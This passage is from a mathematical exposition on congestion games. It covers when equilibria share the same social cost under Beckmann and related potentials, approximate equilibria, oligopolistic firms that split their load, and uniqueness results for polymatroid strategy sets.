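Two equilibria can minimise the same potential and still have different social costs, as in the example of the neighbours at the pond. The rest of the proof therefore uses the fact that the Beckmann potential has a separate term for each resource. Let $x$ and $y$ be the loads in two equilibria. If a fraction $1-t$ of each population follows the first equilibrium and a fraction $t$ follows the second, the load on resource $e$ is $(1-t)x_e + ty_e$.

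1. The potential has its minimum value at both equilibria. By convexity it can't be higher anywhere on the segment between them, and it can't be lower than its minimum. It is therefore constant on the segment.
2. Each resource's term is a convex function of $t$, so it never rises above the straight line between its end values. If one term dipped below its line, no other term could make up the difference, and the sum would not be constant. Every term is therefore linear in $t$.
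3. The slope of resource $e$'s term is $(y_e - x_e)\,c_e((1-t)x_e + ty_e)$. This is constant only if $x_e = y_e$ or if $c_e$ takes the same value at every load between $x_e$ and $y_e$. In both cases $c_e(x_e) = c_e(y_e)$.
4. Every resource has the same cost in both equilibria, so every route does too. The cheapest route open to population $k$ has some cost $\lambda_k$, the same in both, and every member of the population pays it. The social cost of both equilibria is $\sum_k r_k \lambda_k$.

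The price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore equal in every game of this kind. The proof also shows that each user's cost is the same in every equilibrium, and it doesn't require all users to have the same routes.

Loads can still differ where a cost function is flat. Suppose one unit of commuters lives in the north of a town and one unit in the south. Those in the north can take a bridge, which costs its load, or a northern road that always costs 1. Those in the south can take a southern road that always costs 2, or an approach road that always costs 1, followed by the bridge. Two of the equilibria are:

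| Who uses the bridge | Cost to each northerner | Cost to each southerner | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the northerners | 1 | 2 | 1/2 + 2 = 5/2 | 3 |
| All the southerners | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 5/2 | 3 |

The northern road is empty in one equilibrium and carries a full unit in the other. Any mixture of the two groups that puts a total load of 1 on the bridge is also an equilibrium. If all costs were strictly increasing, step 3 would imply $x_e = y_e$, so the loads would be unique.

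There is a shorter argument that doesn't use the potential at all. At the equilibrium with loads $x$, nobody can save by rerouting at current costs, so $\sum_e (y_e - x_e)c_e(x_e) \ge 0$. At the equilibrium with loads $y$, the same reasoning gives $\sum_e (y_e - x_e)c_e(y_e) \le 0$. Subtracting one from the other,

$$\sum_e (y_e - x_e)\bigl(c_e(y_e) - c_e(x_e)\bigr) \le 0.$$

But no term in this sum can be negative, because costs never fall with load. So every term is zero, and each resource has the same cost in both equilibria. The inequality is the exact case of a lemma that Cheng and Jiang (2026) describe as folklore in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* The two conditions don't combine this way for indivisible players, because such a player compares the current cost with the cost at $x_e + 1$.

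Users can't change the social cost by coordinating through a mediator either. In *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2023) prove that if the potential is convex, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of ordinary equilibria. This is a nonatomic counterpart of Neyman's theorem. Their result also covers users who learn over many rounds. A population's average cost converges to the equilibrium cost if, in the long run, no fixed route would have served it better on average than the routes it took.

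The claim is then approximately true for large finite games. Koessler and colleagues show that when the potential of the nonatomic game is convex and each player's share of the load shrinks to zero, the flows in correlated equilibria, which include all Nash equilibria, approach mixtures of the nonatomic equilibria. For the 200 travellers, tossing coins adds 0.05 minutes to the average trip. With 2,000 travellers who each cause a tenth as much delay, it would add 0.005 minutes.

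### When costs fall with use

Even with a continuum of users, equilibria can have different social costs if an app's cost falls as more people use it. Suppose a unit mass of tiny users plays the earlier game with two messaging apps. When a share $x$ of them use an app, the cost to each is $2 - 2x$ on A and $2 - x$ on B. Everyone using A and everyone using B are still both equilibria, now with social costs of 0 and 1. This game also has a potential, but it is not convex.

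A game with a non-convex potential can still have a single equilibrium cost, as in Koessler and colleagues' example of the El Farol bar game. Staying at home always costs 1. Going to the bar costs 2 if it is empty, 0 if half the population is there and 2 if everyone is, and the cost changes linearly in between. There are three equilibria, in which nobody, a quarter of the population or three quarters of the population goes. Their potentials are 1, 9/8 and 7/8 respectively, so only the last minimises the potential, but the social cost is 1 in all three because some people always stay at home, and they would go to the bar if it cost less than staying at home.

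Here a mediator can do better. With probability 1/3 the mediator tells everyone to stay at home, and with probability 2/3 sends a random half of the population to the bar. Someone told to stay at home thinks it equally likely that the bar is empty or half full, so going would cost 1 on average, as staying does. Someone told to go knows that the bar will be half full, so going costs nothing. Everyone therefore obeys, and the average cost is 2/3.

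Falling costs can also produce equilibria that all minimise the potential but have different social costs. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) gives an example with many equilibria. We can picture it as a street of length 1 with a café at each end and people spread evenly along it. Each person's cost is 1 plus the distance to the café they choose, minus the share of people who choose it.

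For any point $s$ on the street, it is an equilibrium for everyone to the left of $s$ to use the left café and everyone to the right to use the right one. The potential is 1 in all these equilibria, which is its minimum. The social cost is

$$1 - \frac{s^2 + (1-s)^2}{2},$$

which is 3/4 if the cafés share the customers equally and 1/2 if everyone goes to the same one.

### Users who react differently to congestion

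So far, all users of a resource have faced the same congestion cost. Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The Uniqueness Property for Networks with Several Origin-Destination Pairs*, point out that if these costs differ between users, equilibrium costs need not be unique, even if all costs rise with load.

One example has three stretches of road, R, S and T, and three groups of drivers. Each group can take a route through town or a bypass with a fixed travel time. Each group meets a delay on only one stretch, and that delay equals the total load there.

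| Group | Mass | Route through town | Stretch that delays the group | Cost of the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | R, S and T | R | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | R and S | S | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | R and T | T | 2.5 |

If only group 1 drives through town, all three stretches have a load of 3. Group 1's cost is 3, which is less than the 3.5 of its bypass, and the other groups prefer their bypasses at 2.5. This is an equilibrium with a social cost of $9 + 5 + 5 = 19$. If groups 2 and 3 drive through town instead, R has a load of 4 and S and T have loads of 2. Group 1 then prefers its bypass at 3.5, and the other groups each have a cost of 2. This is also an equilibrium, with a social cost of $10.5 + 4 + 4 = 18.5$.

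In the shorter argument above, we added up the users' conditions resource by resource. That works only if all users of a resource have the same cost there, except for fixed differences between users. We can treat each user's fixed cost as the cost of a private resource.

The example depends on all three groups sharing R. Meunier and Pradeau study ring roads, on which each driver can go clockwise or anticlockwise. They show that equilibrium loads are unique for all strictly increasing, user-specific costs if and only if each stretch, in each direction, lies on the routes of at most two origin-destination pairs. For every other ring, they construct affine costs with two different equilibrium flows.

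### Users who contribute differently to congestion

Users may also differ in how much congestion they cause. Suppose a lorry adds as much load as two cars, but everyone on a road has the same delay. When some lorries switch roads, they change the difference in delay between the roads by twice as much as the same number of cars would. An exact potential requires the effect of lorries on cars to equal the effect of cars on lorries, so this game has no exact potential. Sandholm (2009) gives the precise form of this symmetry condition in *Large Population Potential Games*. Dupont and colleagues prove that a broad class of nonatomic games has no exact potential when users contribute unequally to congestion.

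All equilibria of the game with lorries nevertheless have the same social cost. If we double the lorries' costs, their choices stay the same but the two effects become equal, so the game has a weighted potential. Equivalently, we can count each lorry driver's equilibrium condition twice in the shorter argument, which then shows that each road has the same cost in every equilibrium.

This rescaling generally fails when congestion depends on several quantities. Dupont and colleagues apply their model to electric vehicle charging stations, where drivers need different amounts of energy. Their game generally has no potential, but they prove that its equilibrium is unique if each driver uses one station, costs never fall as any measure of load rises, and a negligible share of drivers is indifferent between stations.

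When we compare two equilibria, the station whose congestion cost rises most from the first to the second becomes no more attractive relative to any other station, so nobody switches to it. All its users in the second equilibrium were therefore already using it in the first, so no measure of its load has risen, and neither has its cost. Since no other station's cost rises more, no station's cost has risen. Reversing the comparison shows that none has fallen. An exact potential is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for all equilibria to have the same social cost.

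### Approximate equilibria

Drivers may not notice that another route is slightly faster, or may not care. A flow is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium if no route in use has a cost more than $1 + \varepsilon$ times that of the lowest-cost alternative. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can change the social cost considerably.

Cheng and Jiang illustrate this with ten copies of Pigou's two-road network placed end to end. In equilibrium, all the traffic takes the variable road in every copy, and each trip takes 10 units of time. If instead a tenth of the traffic takes the fixed road in the first copy only, another tenth in the second copy only, and so on, each variable road has a load of 0.9. Every driver's trip then takes $9 \times 0.9 + 1 = 9.1$, while the route that uses only variable roads takes 9. Everyone is on a route only about 1% slower than the fastest, yet trips are 9% shorter than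 in equilibrium.

With $h$ copies, the tolerance is $\varepsilon = 1/(h(h-1))$ and the saving is $1/h - 1/h^2$, or roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The square root comes from the inequality in the shorter argument. If $x$ is an equilibrium and $y$ an approximate one, it becomes

$$\sum_e (y_e - x_e)\bigl(c_e(y_e) - c_e(x_e)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \sum_e x_e\, c_e(y_e).$$

Each term on the left is a change in load times a change in cost. With affine costs, doubling all the changes in load makes the left-hand side four times as large. A bound of order $\varepsilon$ on the left-hand side therefore allows changes in load of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

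Cheng and Jiang prove that this is the worst that can happen. If costs are polynomials of degree at most $d$ with non-negative coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is small, the social cost can fall or rise by a fraction of at most about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, regardless of the number of resources and populations. Their exact bound for affine costs shows that no game with such costs can save more than 9% at the same tolerance, so the ten-copy example is optimal.

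The limits are tighter on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If the longest route has $h$ edges, the social cost can fall by a fraction of at most about $h\varepsilon$ and rise by at most $\varepsilon$. The chain of copies of Pigou's roads is such a network, and the reduction there is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ only because the chain gets longer as the tolerance shrinks. In networks with an edge that crosses between routes, changes of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ are possible even if no route has more than three edges.

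### When equilibrium is also optimal

Equilibria that all have the same social cost may all be wasteful, as Pigou's roads show, and can even be worse for everyone than another flow. *Social Optimality and Cooperation in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2002) describes a journey in two stages. In each stage, one unit of drivers chooses between a left road, which takes $1 + 4x$ minutes at load $x$, and a right road, which takes $6 + x$ minutes. In equilibrium, everyone goes left twice and takes 10 minutes. If half went left then right and the other half went right then left, everyone would take 9.5 minutes. The average is lowest, at 9.1 minutes, when 70% of the drivers go left twice and 30% go right twice, but those who go right then take 12.6 minutes.

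Equilibrium is optimal if every cost is a multiple of the same power of the load, $c_e(x) = a_e x^\beta$ with $a_e$ and $\beta$ non-negative. The integral of each cost is then $a_e x_e^{\beta+1}/(\beta+1)$, so

$$\text{social cost} = \sum_e a_e x_e^{\beta+1} = (\beta+1)\,\Phi(x).$$

When each road's cost is proportional to its traffic, the same flows minimise the potential and the social cost. For example, if two roads cost $x$ and $2x$, where $x$ is the share of traffic on that road, two thirds of the traffic takes the first road both in equilibrium and at the optimum. If the second road also has a fixed cost of 1/2, the first road's share is 5/6 in equilibrium but 3/4 at the optimum, and the social cost is 0.833 in equilibrium instead of 0.8125.

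Milchtaich asks which congestion costs would make equilibria optimal whatever the fixed costs or benefits of the options. Each user in this model chooses one facility, such as a session at a conference, and gets a fixed benefit minus a congestion cost that rises with the share of people there. If there are at least three facilities, and the social cost of adding users to a facility rises with their number, the answer is that congestion costs must be logarithmic:

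$$c_j(x) = \log_a x + b_j,$$

with the same base $a > 1$ for every facility.

An extra user at a facility with load $x$ raises the total cost to the people already there by $x\,c_j'(x)$. For logarithmic costs, this equals $1/\ln a$ at every facility and every load. Users ignore this harm to others, but since it is the same wherever they go, ignoring it doesn't distort their choices. The potential gives the same result. With natural logarithms, the integral of $\ln u$ from 0 to $x$ is $x \ln x - x$, so total congestion cost exceeds the congestion part of the potential by the sum of the loads, which is always 1.

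No other costs work in general, because we can make any division of the users an equilibrium by choosing the fixed benefits. For that division to be optimal, $x\,c_j'(x)$ at each facility's load must be equal across facilities. With three facilities, we can keep the load on one constant while moving users between the other two, so $x\,c_j'(x)$ can't vary with load. With only two facilities, the load on one determines the load on the other, so some other pairs of cost functions also work.

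## A few players who can split their load

The drivers in the previous section are too small to feel the congestion they cause. A freight firm with a large share of a road's traffic does feel it, because each extra lorry slows the firm's other lorries. In *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009) study such firms, which can divide their shipments among routes as they please.

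If costs are affine, all equilibria of such a game have the same social cost, even when the firms differ in size, origin and destination. The proof uses an exact potential. With nonlinear costs, the game generally has no exact potential, but all equilibria still have the same social cost if the firms are identical.

### The marginal cost each firm equalises

Firm $i$ has a fixed load to send and puts an amount $x_{i,e}$ of it on resource $e$. The total load there is $x_e = \sum_i x_{i,e}$, and the firm pays

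$$\text{cost}_i(x) = \sum_e x_{i,e}\,c_e(x_e).$$

We assume that each $c_e$ is smooth and never falls with load, and that $x\,c_e(x)$ is convex. If the firm adds a little more load to resource $e$, its cost rises at the rate

$$m_{i,e} = c_e(x_e) + x_{i,e}\,c_e'(x_e).$$

The first term is the extra shipment's own delay, and the second is the delay it causes to shipments the firm already has on that resource. The second term would be $x_e\,c_e'(x_e)$ for a planner, who counts the delay to everyone's shipments, and zero for a negligible driver.

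At an equilibrium, every route a firm uses has the lowest total marginal cost among its routes. In other words, for any other way $z$ of dividing firm $i$'s load,

$$\sum_e m_{i,e}\,(z_e - x_{i,e}) \ge 0.$$

This condition is also sufficient, because each firm's cost is a convex function of its own loads.

In an example by Cominetti and colleagues, one firm has 2 units to send and another has 3. Each has a private road, and they share a third. The cost per unit equals the load on the smaller firm's private road and on the shared road, and twice the load on the larger firm's private road. In equilibrium, the smaller firm puts 0.52 units on the shared road and the larger firm puts 1.91. Each firm's marginal cost is then the same on both roads it uses, at 2.96 for the smaller firm and 4.35 for the larger. The social cost is 10.48. If the same load were split among negligible drivers, they would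 reach the optimum of 10, since every cost here is proportional to load. The firms overload the shared road because each ignores the delay it causes the other.

### An exact potential for affine costs

Let each resource cost $a_e x + b_e$, with $a_e \ge 0$. An exact potential is

$$\Phi(x) = \sum_e \left[\frac{a_e}{2}\Bigl(x_e^2 + \sum_i x_{i,e}^2\Bigr) + b_e x_e\right].$$

The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $x_{i,e}$ is $a_e x_e + a_e x_{i,e} + b_e$, which is the firm's marginal cost $m_{i,e}$. So when a firm changes its own loads, its cost and $\Phi$ change by the same amount.

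The sum of squares distinguishes this potential from the Beckmann potential. With a single firm, the sum equals $x_e^2$, and $\Phi$ is the social cost. With very many small firms, the sum is close to zero, and $\Phi$ is close to the Beckmann potential. If each player had one unit and couldn't split it, every $x_{i,e}$ would be 0 or 1, the squares would add up to $x_e$, and $\Phi$ would be Rosenthal's potential.

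Each term of $\Phi$ is either linear or a square with a non-negative coefficient, so $\Phi$ is convex. The strategy sets are also convex, so every equilibrium minimises $\Phi$. This doesn't by itself determine the social cost, as the example of the neighbours at the pond showed.

As in the proof for negligible drivers, $\Phi$ is constant on the segment between any two equilibria $x$ and $y$. On a resource with $a_e > 0$, the sum of squares makes the resource's term in $\Phi$ strictly convex in the vector of firms' loads. If any firm's load there differed between $x$ and $y$, $\Phi$ would be below its minimum at the midpoint of the segment. Every firm therefore has the same load on every such resource in both equilibria.

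Resources with $a_e = 0$ need a separate argument, because loads on them can differ between equilibria. For example, if two parallel roads both have a constant cost of 1, any division of the traffic is an equilibrium. Suppose firm $i$ switches from $x_i$ to $y_i$ while the others stay at $x$. Its loads on the congestible resources don't change, so neither does its cost there. Since $x$ is an equilibrium, the switch can't lower the firm's cost on the constant-cost resources. Since $y$ is also an equilibrium, the same argument shows that switching back can't lower it either. Every firm therefore has the same cost in both equilibria, so the social cost is the same too.

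Cominetti and colleagues call such an equilibrium "essentially unique", because the players could not tell two equilibria apart by their costs. Randomising does not add worse outcomes either, because by Neyman's theorem every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of minimisers of $\Phi$, which all have the same social cost.

### Curved costs

The derivative test shows why this potential doesn't extend to other cost functions. On a single shared resource, the mixed derivatives for firms $i$ and $j$ are

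$$c_e'(x_e) + x_{i,e}\,c_e''(x_e) \quad\text{and}\quad c_e'(x_e) + x_{j,e}\,c_e''(x_e).$$

An exact potential requires the two firms' marginal costs on a resource to respond equally to each other's load. If the cost is curved, the responses are equal only when both firms have the same load on the resource. With an upward curve, extra traffic from one firm raises the other's marginal cost more when the other has the larger load. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, notes that potentials are generally unavailable even for quadratic costs.

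There are exceptions, because differences on separate roads can cancel. Suppose two firms each divide one unit between two roads, and each road's cost per unit is the square of its total load. The firm with more load on one road has less on the other by the same amount. Both mixed derivatives therefore equal 6 everywhere, and the game has an exact potential. If the second road had a constant cost, it would not offset the difference on the first, and the game would have no exact potential.

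For indivisible loads of different sizes, affine costs are again the only ones that guarantee an exact potential. Harks and colleagues showed, however, that a weighted potential exists for exponential costs $a e^{\varphi x} + b$ with the same $\varphi$ on every resource. This second result doesn't hold for divisible loads. If one firm adds some load to a shared resource and another removes the same amount, $c_e'$ and $c_e''$ stay the same but the two mixed derivatives change in opposite directions, so no fixed weights can keep them in proportion.

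Affine costs don't guarantee an exact potential if they differ between firms. If resource $e$ costs firm $i$ an amount $a_{i,e}x_e + b_{i,e}$ per unit, the mixed derivatives for firms $i$ and $j$ are $a_{i,e}$ and $a_{j,e}$, which may not be equal. Klimm and Warode (2020) prove in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* that computing an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. When the firms share the same affine costs, minimising the convex function $\Phi$ gives an equilibrium quickly.

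### Identical firms and a substitute for the potential

Now let all $n$ firms have the same load and the same routes. In a symmetric profile each firm has $x_e/n$ on resource $e$, so its marginal cost there is

$$c_e(x_e) + \frac{x_e}{n}\,c_e'(x_e).$$

This depends only on the total load, and it is the derivative of one term of

$$\Psi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e x_e\,c_e(x_e) + \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_e \int_0^{x_e} c_e(u)\,du.$$

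The first part of $\Psi$ is $1/n$ of the social cost, and the second is $(n-1)/n$ of the Beckmann potential. Both parts are convex, so a list of total loads minimises $\Psi$ if and only if the slope of $\Psi$ is nonnegative in every feasible direction. A firm's possible strategies are the feasible totals divided by $n$, so this is the same as the equilibrium condition for one firm in the symmetric profile. The total loads of symmetric equilibria are therefore exactly the minimisers of $\Psi$. Cominetti and colleagues prove that any minimiser, divided equally among the firms, is an equilibrium.

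They conclude from this that the game is a potential game, but $\Psi$ is not an exact potential. In *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity*, Zhang and Ghanem (2020) use the same weights, $1/n$ and $1-1/n$, for firms that divide equal resources among several markets. They state that their game is not a potential game.

$\Psi$ is not an exact potential. Suppose two firms each divide one unit between a congestible road, whose cost per unit equals its total load $s$, and a road whose cost per unit is always 1. Then $\Psi = \tfrac{3}{4}s^2 - s + 2$, which is lowest at $s = 2/3$. The firms are in equilibrium when each sends 1/3 of a unit down the congestible road. If one of them then moves its load off that road, its cost rises by 1/9 but $\Psi$ rises by only 1/12. Minimising $\Psi$ also gives only the equilibrium total on each road, not each firm's share of it. If one firm sends 2/3 of a unit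 down the congestible road and the other sends nothing, $\Psi$ is still at its minimum, but the first firm's marginal cost is 4/3 on that road and only 1 on the other.

So we need another way to rule out asymmetric equilibria. Cominetti and colleagues rely on a 1993 result by Ariel Orda, Raphael Rom and Nahum Shimkin that the equilibrium is unique when all players have the same demand. Zhang and Ghanem give a short proof for their markets, and the idea works in any network. In an equilibrium, firm $i$ can't gain by moving slightly towards firm $j$'s strategy, and firm $j$ can't gain by moving slightly towards firm $i$'s. When we add the two conditions, the terms in $c_e(x_e)$ cancel because both firms face the same total loads. What remains is

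$$-\sum_e c_e'(x_e)\,(x_{i,e} - x_{j,e})^2 \ge 0.$$

The two firms must therefore have equal loads wherever $c_e'(x_e)$ is positive. If all costs are strictly increasing, every equilibrium is symmetric, and there is only one equilibrium because $\Psi$ is then strictly convex.

Firms can have different equilibrium loads on a resource whose cost curve is flat. Giving every firm the average of their strategies leaves all total loads and marginal costs unchanged, so the result is a symmetric equilibrium with the same social cost. With two or more firms, the total loads in two symmetric equilibria can differ only on resources whose cost is constant between the two loads. Moving from one equilibrium to the other therefore changes the social cost and the Beckmann potential by the same amount. Their weighted average, $\Psi$, is the same at both equilibria, so the social cost is too.

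When identical firms can split their load, all equilibria thus have the same social cost, even if the firms' costs are not affine and the game has no exact potential. The proof uses the convexity of $\Psi$ and the comparison between firms in place of the potential used for affine costs.

### More firms, higher social cost

Suppose the total load stays the same but more identical firms share it. Cominetti and colleagues prove that the social cost of equilibrium can't fall. Let $C$ be the social cost and $B$ the Beckmann potential. Multiplying $\Psi$ by the number of firms shows that $n$ firms minimise $C + (n-1)B$. Let $x$ be the equilibrium loads with $n$ firms and $y$ those with a smaller number, $k$. Then

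$$C(y) + (k-1)B(y) \le C(x) + (k-1)B(x),$$
$$C(x) + (n-1)B(x) \le C(y) + (n-1)B(y).$$

Adding these inequalities gives $B(x) \le B(y)$, and the first then gives $C(y) \le C(x)$. As the number of firms grows, the weight on the social cost shrinks and the equilibrium approaches the one for negligible drivers, which has the highest social cost in the sequence.

Pigou's two roads show how quickly this happens. One unit of traffic belongs to $n$ identical firms, and $x$ is the total load on the congestible road. A firm's marginal cost is $x + x/n$ there and 1 on the fixed road. Setting these equal gives

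$$x = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{social cost} = x^2 + 1 - x = \frac{n^2+n+1}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The optimum is still 3/4. The last column of the table shows the highest possible ratio in any game with $n$ identical firms and affine costs, from a bound by Cominetti and colleagues.

| Identical firms | Load on congestible road | Social cost | Ratio to optimum | Highest ratio for affine costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
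| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 1.037 | 1.067 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 13/16 | 1.083 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 111/121 | 1.223 | 1.254 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The bound comes from the equilibrium condition. If $x$ are the equilibrium loads and $y$ the optimal ones, then

$$\sum_e \left(\frac{n+1}{n}a_e x_e^2 + b_e x_e\right) \le \sum_e \left(\frac{n+1}{n}a_e x_e y_e + b_e y_e\right).$$

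Since a square is never negative, $\frac{n+1}{n}x_e y_e \le y_e^2 + \frac{(n+1)^2}{4n^2}x_e^2$. Substituting this on the right and collecting the terms in $x_e^2$ gives

$$C(x) \le \frac{4n^2}{(n+1)(3n-1)}\,C(y).$$

A version of Pigou's roads reaches the bound. Each of $n$ firms has one unit of traffic, and the congestible road costs $x/(n+1)$ per unit instead of $x$. If all the traffic uses it, each firm's marginal cost is $n/(n+1) + 1/(n+1) = 1$, which equals the cost of the fixed road, so no firm gains by moving traffic there. The social cost is then $n^2/(n+1)$, compared with $(3n-1)/4$ at the optimum.

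A toll can remove the inefficiency. For identical firms it should equal $(1 - 1/n)\,x_e\,c_e'(x_e)$ per unit, calculated at the optimal loads, because each firm already takes $1/n$ of the delay it causes into account. On Pigou's congestible road, the toll is 1/4 for two firms and 1/2 for negligible drivers.

Unequal firm sizes can change the equilibrium. If two firms own 40% and 60% of the traffic on Pigou's roads, each still sends 1/3 of a unit down the congestible road, so the social cost is unchanged. If they own 20% and 80%, the smaller firm has less than 1/3 of a unit to send. It sends all 0.2 down the congestible road, the larger firm sends 0.4, and the social cost falls to 0.76. Minimising $\Psi$ gives the wrong total here. Cominetti and colleagues show that minimising $\Psi$ still gives the right total for unequal firms with a common origin and destination, provided that every resource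 in use carries some load from every firm.

Combining small users into a firm can also raise the total cost, including the firm's own. In another example by Cominetti and colleagues, two groups, each with one unit of traffic, share a road whose cost equals its load. The first group consists of individually negligible drivers, whose alternative costs 1.9. The second group's alternative costs 2.8.

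If the second group also consists of negligible drivers, all of them use the shared road. Drivers from the first group join them until the load reaches 1.9, so everyone's cost is 1.9 and the social cost is 3.8. If a single firm controls the second group, it diverts 0.1 of a unit to the higher-cost alternative to relieve congestion for its other traffic. But drivers from the first group replace that traffic, so the load on the shared road stays at 1.9. The firm's cost rises from 1.9 to 1.99, and the social cost rises to 3.89. The optimum is 2.9, so the ratio is 1.341, slightly above the limit of 4/3 for negligible drivers. For any $n$ splittable players and affine costs, Cominetti and colleagues give an upper bound of $(3n+1)/(2n+2)$, which approaches 3/2 as $n$ grows.

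### Different firms and curved costs

When firms differ and costs are curved, neither $\Phi$ nor $\Psi$ is generally available, and there can be several equilibria. Researchers already knew that several equilibria could exist if firms had different cost functions for the same road. *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, 2009) gave the first examples in which all firms on a road have the same cost function.

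They also determined which networks guarantee a unique equilibrium for all costs $c_e$ that never fall and make $x\,c_e(x)$ strictly convex. Two players have the same type if they have the same load, origin and destination.

| Players | Networks that guarantee a unique equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two players | Generalised series-parallel: series-parallel networks, possibly with dead ends attached |
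| Any number, of two types, all with the same origin and destination | Series-parallel |
| More than two types | Generalised nearly-parallel, a class that excludes some series-parallel networks |

A game can have several equilibria with the same social cost. But if costs are strictly increasing, we can always extend a game with several equilibria so that their social costs differ. Two different equilibria must have different total loads on some resource $e$. Otherwise, adding any one firm's equilibrium conditions at the two equilibria, as we did for two identical firms, would show that the firm's own loads were the same in both.

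If the two social costs are equal, we can make them differ by adding a firm with load $\delta$ that can use only resource $e$, and changing the cost there to $c_e(x - \delta)$ for loads of at least $\delta$. The other firms' costs and incentives stay the same, so both outcomes remain equilibria. The new firm's cost is $\delta$ times the old cost on $e$, which differs between the two equilibria. Without further conditions, then, firms that split their load can have equilibria with different social costs.

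Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, built on one of these examples to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player's cost is at most a given number.

We can also ask how curved costs may be before uniqueness fails. Harks answers this using the condition that Ui showed to be sufficient for uniqueness. For a small change $u_i$ in each firm's load on one resource, the condition requires

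$$c'(x)\Bigl[\sum_i u_i^2 + \Bigl(\sum_i u_i\Bigr)^2\Bigr] + c''(x)\Bigl(\sum_i x_i u_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i u_i\Bigr) > 0.$$

With an upward curve, only the last term can be negative. This happens when the total load rises although the firms with most of it cut back. In the worst case, one firm has all the load and reduces it by one small unit, while each of the others adds $2/(n-1)$ units. The expression then equals $\bigl(2 + \tfrac{4}{n-1}\bigr)c'(x) - x\,c''(x)$, so the condition on the curve is

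$$x\,c''(x) \le \left(2 + \frac{4}{n-1}\right)c'(x).$$

Harks proves that every game with $n$ players has a unique equilibrium if all its costs satisfy this inequality and the marginal cost $c(x) + x\,c'(x)$ is strictly increasing. Conversely, if a cost function violates either condition, then some network with costs obtained by rescaling that function and adding constants has several equilibria.

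For costs $ax^d + b$ with whole-number $d$, the inequality becomes $d \le 3 + 4/(n-1)$. Linear, quadratic and cubic costs therefore guarantee a unique equilibrium for any number of firms. With two firms the guarantee holds up to degree 7, and with three up to degree 5. The standard road-delay functions of the US Bureau of Public Roads have degree 4, so they guarantee a unique equilibrium for up to five firms, but not for six.

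### Polymatroid strategy sets

A third way to guarantee uniqueness is to restrict what each firm can do with its load. Suppose a firm must store 10 units of goods in three warehouses, with at most 6 units in any one and at most 9 in any two. Its possible strategies form the base polytope of a polymatroid. In general, such a set places a cap $\rho(S)$ on the load a firm can put on each group of resources $S$, and the load on all the resources together must equal the cap for the whole set. The caps can't fall as a group gets larger, and they must satisfy

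$$\rho(S) + \rho(T) \ge \rho(S \cap T) + \rho(S \cup T).$$

This means adding a resource to a larger group raises the cap by no more than adding it to a smaller one. In the example, the first warehouse adds 6 units, the second 3 and the third 1. Parallel roads are the simplest case, with every cap equal to the firm's load. Routes in a general network don't always have this structure, because using one road may require using another.

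Harks and Timmermans (2018), in *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, proved uniqueness for some of these strategy sets and left the general case open. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, settled it in November by proving that the equilibrium is unique for all polymatroid base polytopes if costs are smooth, strictly increasing and convex. Firms may have different loads, caps and cost functions.

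The proof compares two supposed equilibria, $x$ and $y$. If their total loads differ, let $S$ be the resources with more load in $y$. Some firm must have more of its own load on $S$ in $y$ than in $x$. The polymatroid structure guarantees that this firm could shift some load into $S$ at $x$, and make the reverse shift at $y$, using only resources where its own load differs in the right direction. In the simplest case, the shift at $x$ is from a resource $f$ outside $S$ to a resource $e$ in $S$. Writing $m$ for the firm's marginal costs, we get

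$$m_e(x) \ge m_f(x) > m_f(y) \ge m_e(y) > m_e(x),$$

which is impossible. The two weak inequalities hold because neither shift can pay at an equilibrium. The strict ones hold because both the firm's load and the total load on $e$ are lower at $x$, while on $f$ the firm's load is higher and the total is no lower. If the total loads are the same at $x$ and $y$ but some firm's own loads differ, a similar comparison again gives a contradiction.

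Sometimes the firm has to shift load between several resources at once. In an example from Harks, a strategy is a set of links that connects four points without forming a loop. No exchange of a single link works in both directions, but exchanging two links together does. Curtis Greene's theorem on exchanging several elements at once guarantees that a suitable shift always exists.

Harks and Timmermans also studied what happens without this structure when at least three players each divide a load among permitted sets of resources. They showed that if no player's permitted sets are the bases of a matroid, the corresponding structure for sets, one can relabel the resources so that the players' sets overlap in a way that allows several equilibria. Their example is equivalent to three players sending traffic around a triangle of roads, where each player has a direct route and a detour.

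## Reducing the worst case to a symmetric profile

We can find the social cost of the worst equilibrium by studying only symmetric profiles if all equilibria of the game have the same social cost and at least one of them is symmetric. An exact potential can guarantee both conditions if it is smooth and convex and all its minimisers have the same social cost.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a game meets three conditions:

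1. It is symmetric, and all its players choose from the same convex set of strategies.
2. It has an exact potential $\Phi$ that is convex and continuously differentiable.
3. All potential minimisers have the same social cost.

If such a game has an equilibrium, it has a symmetric one whose social cost equals that of the worst equilibrium.

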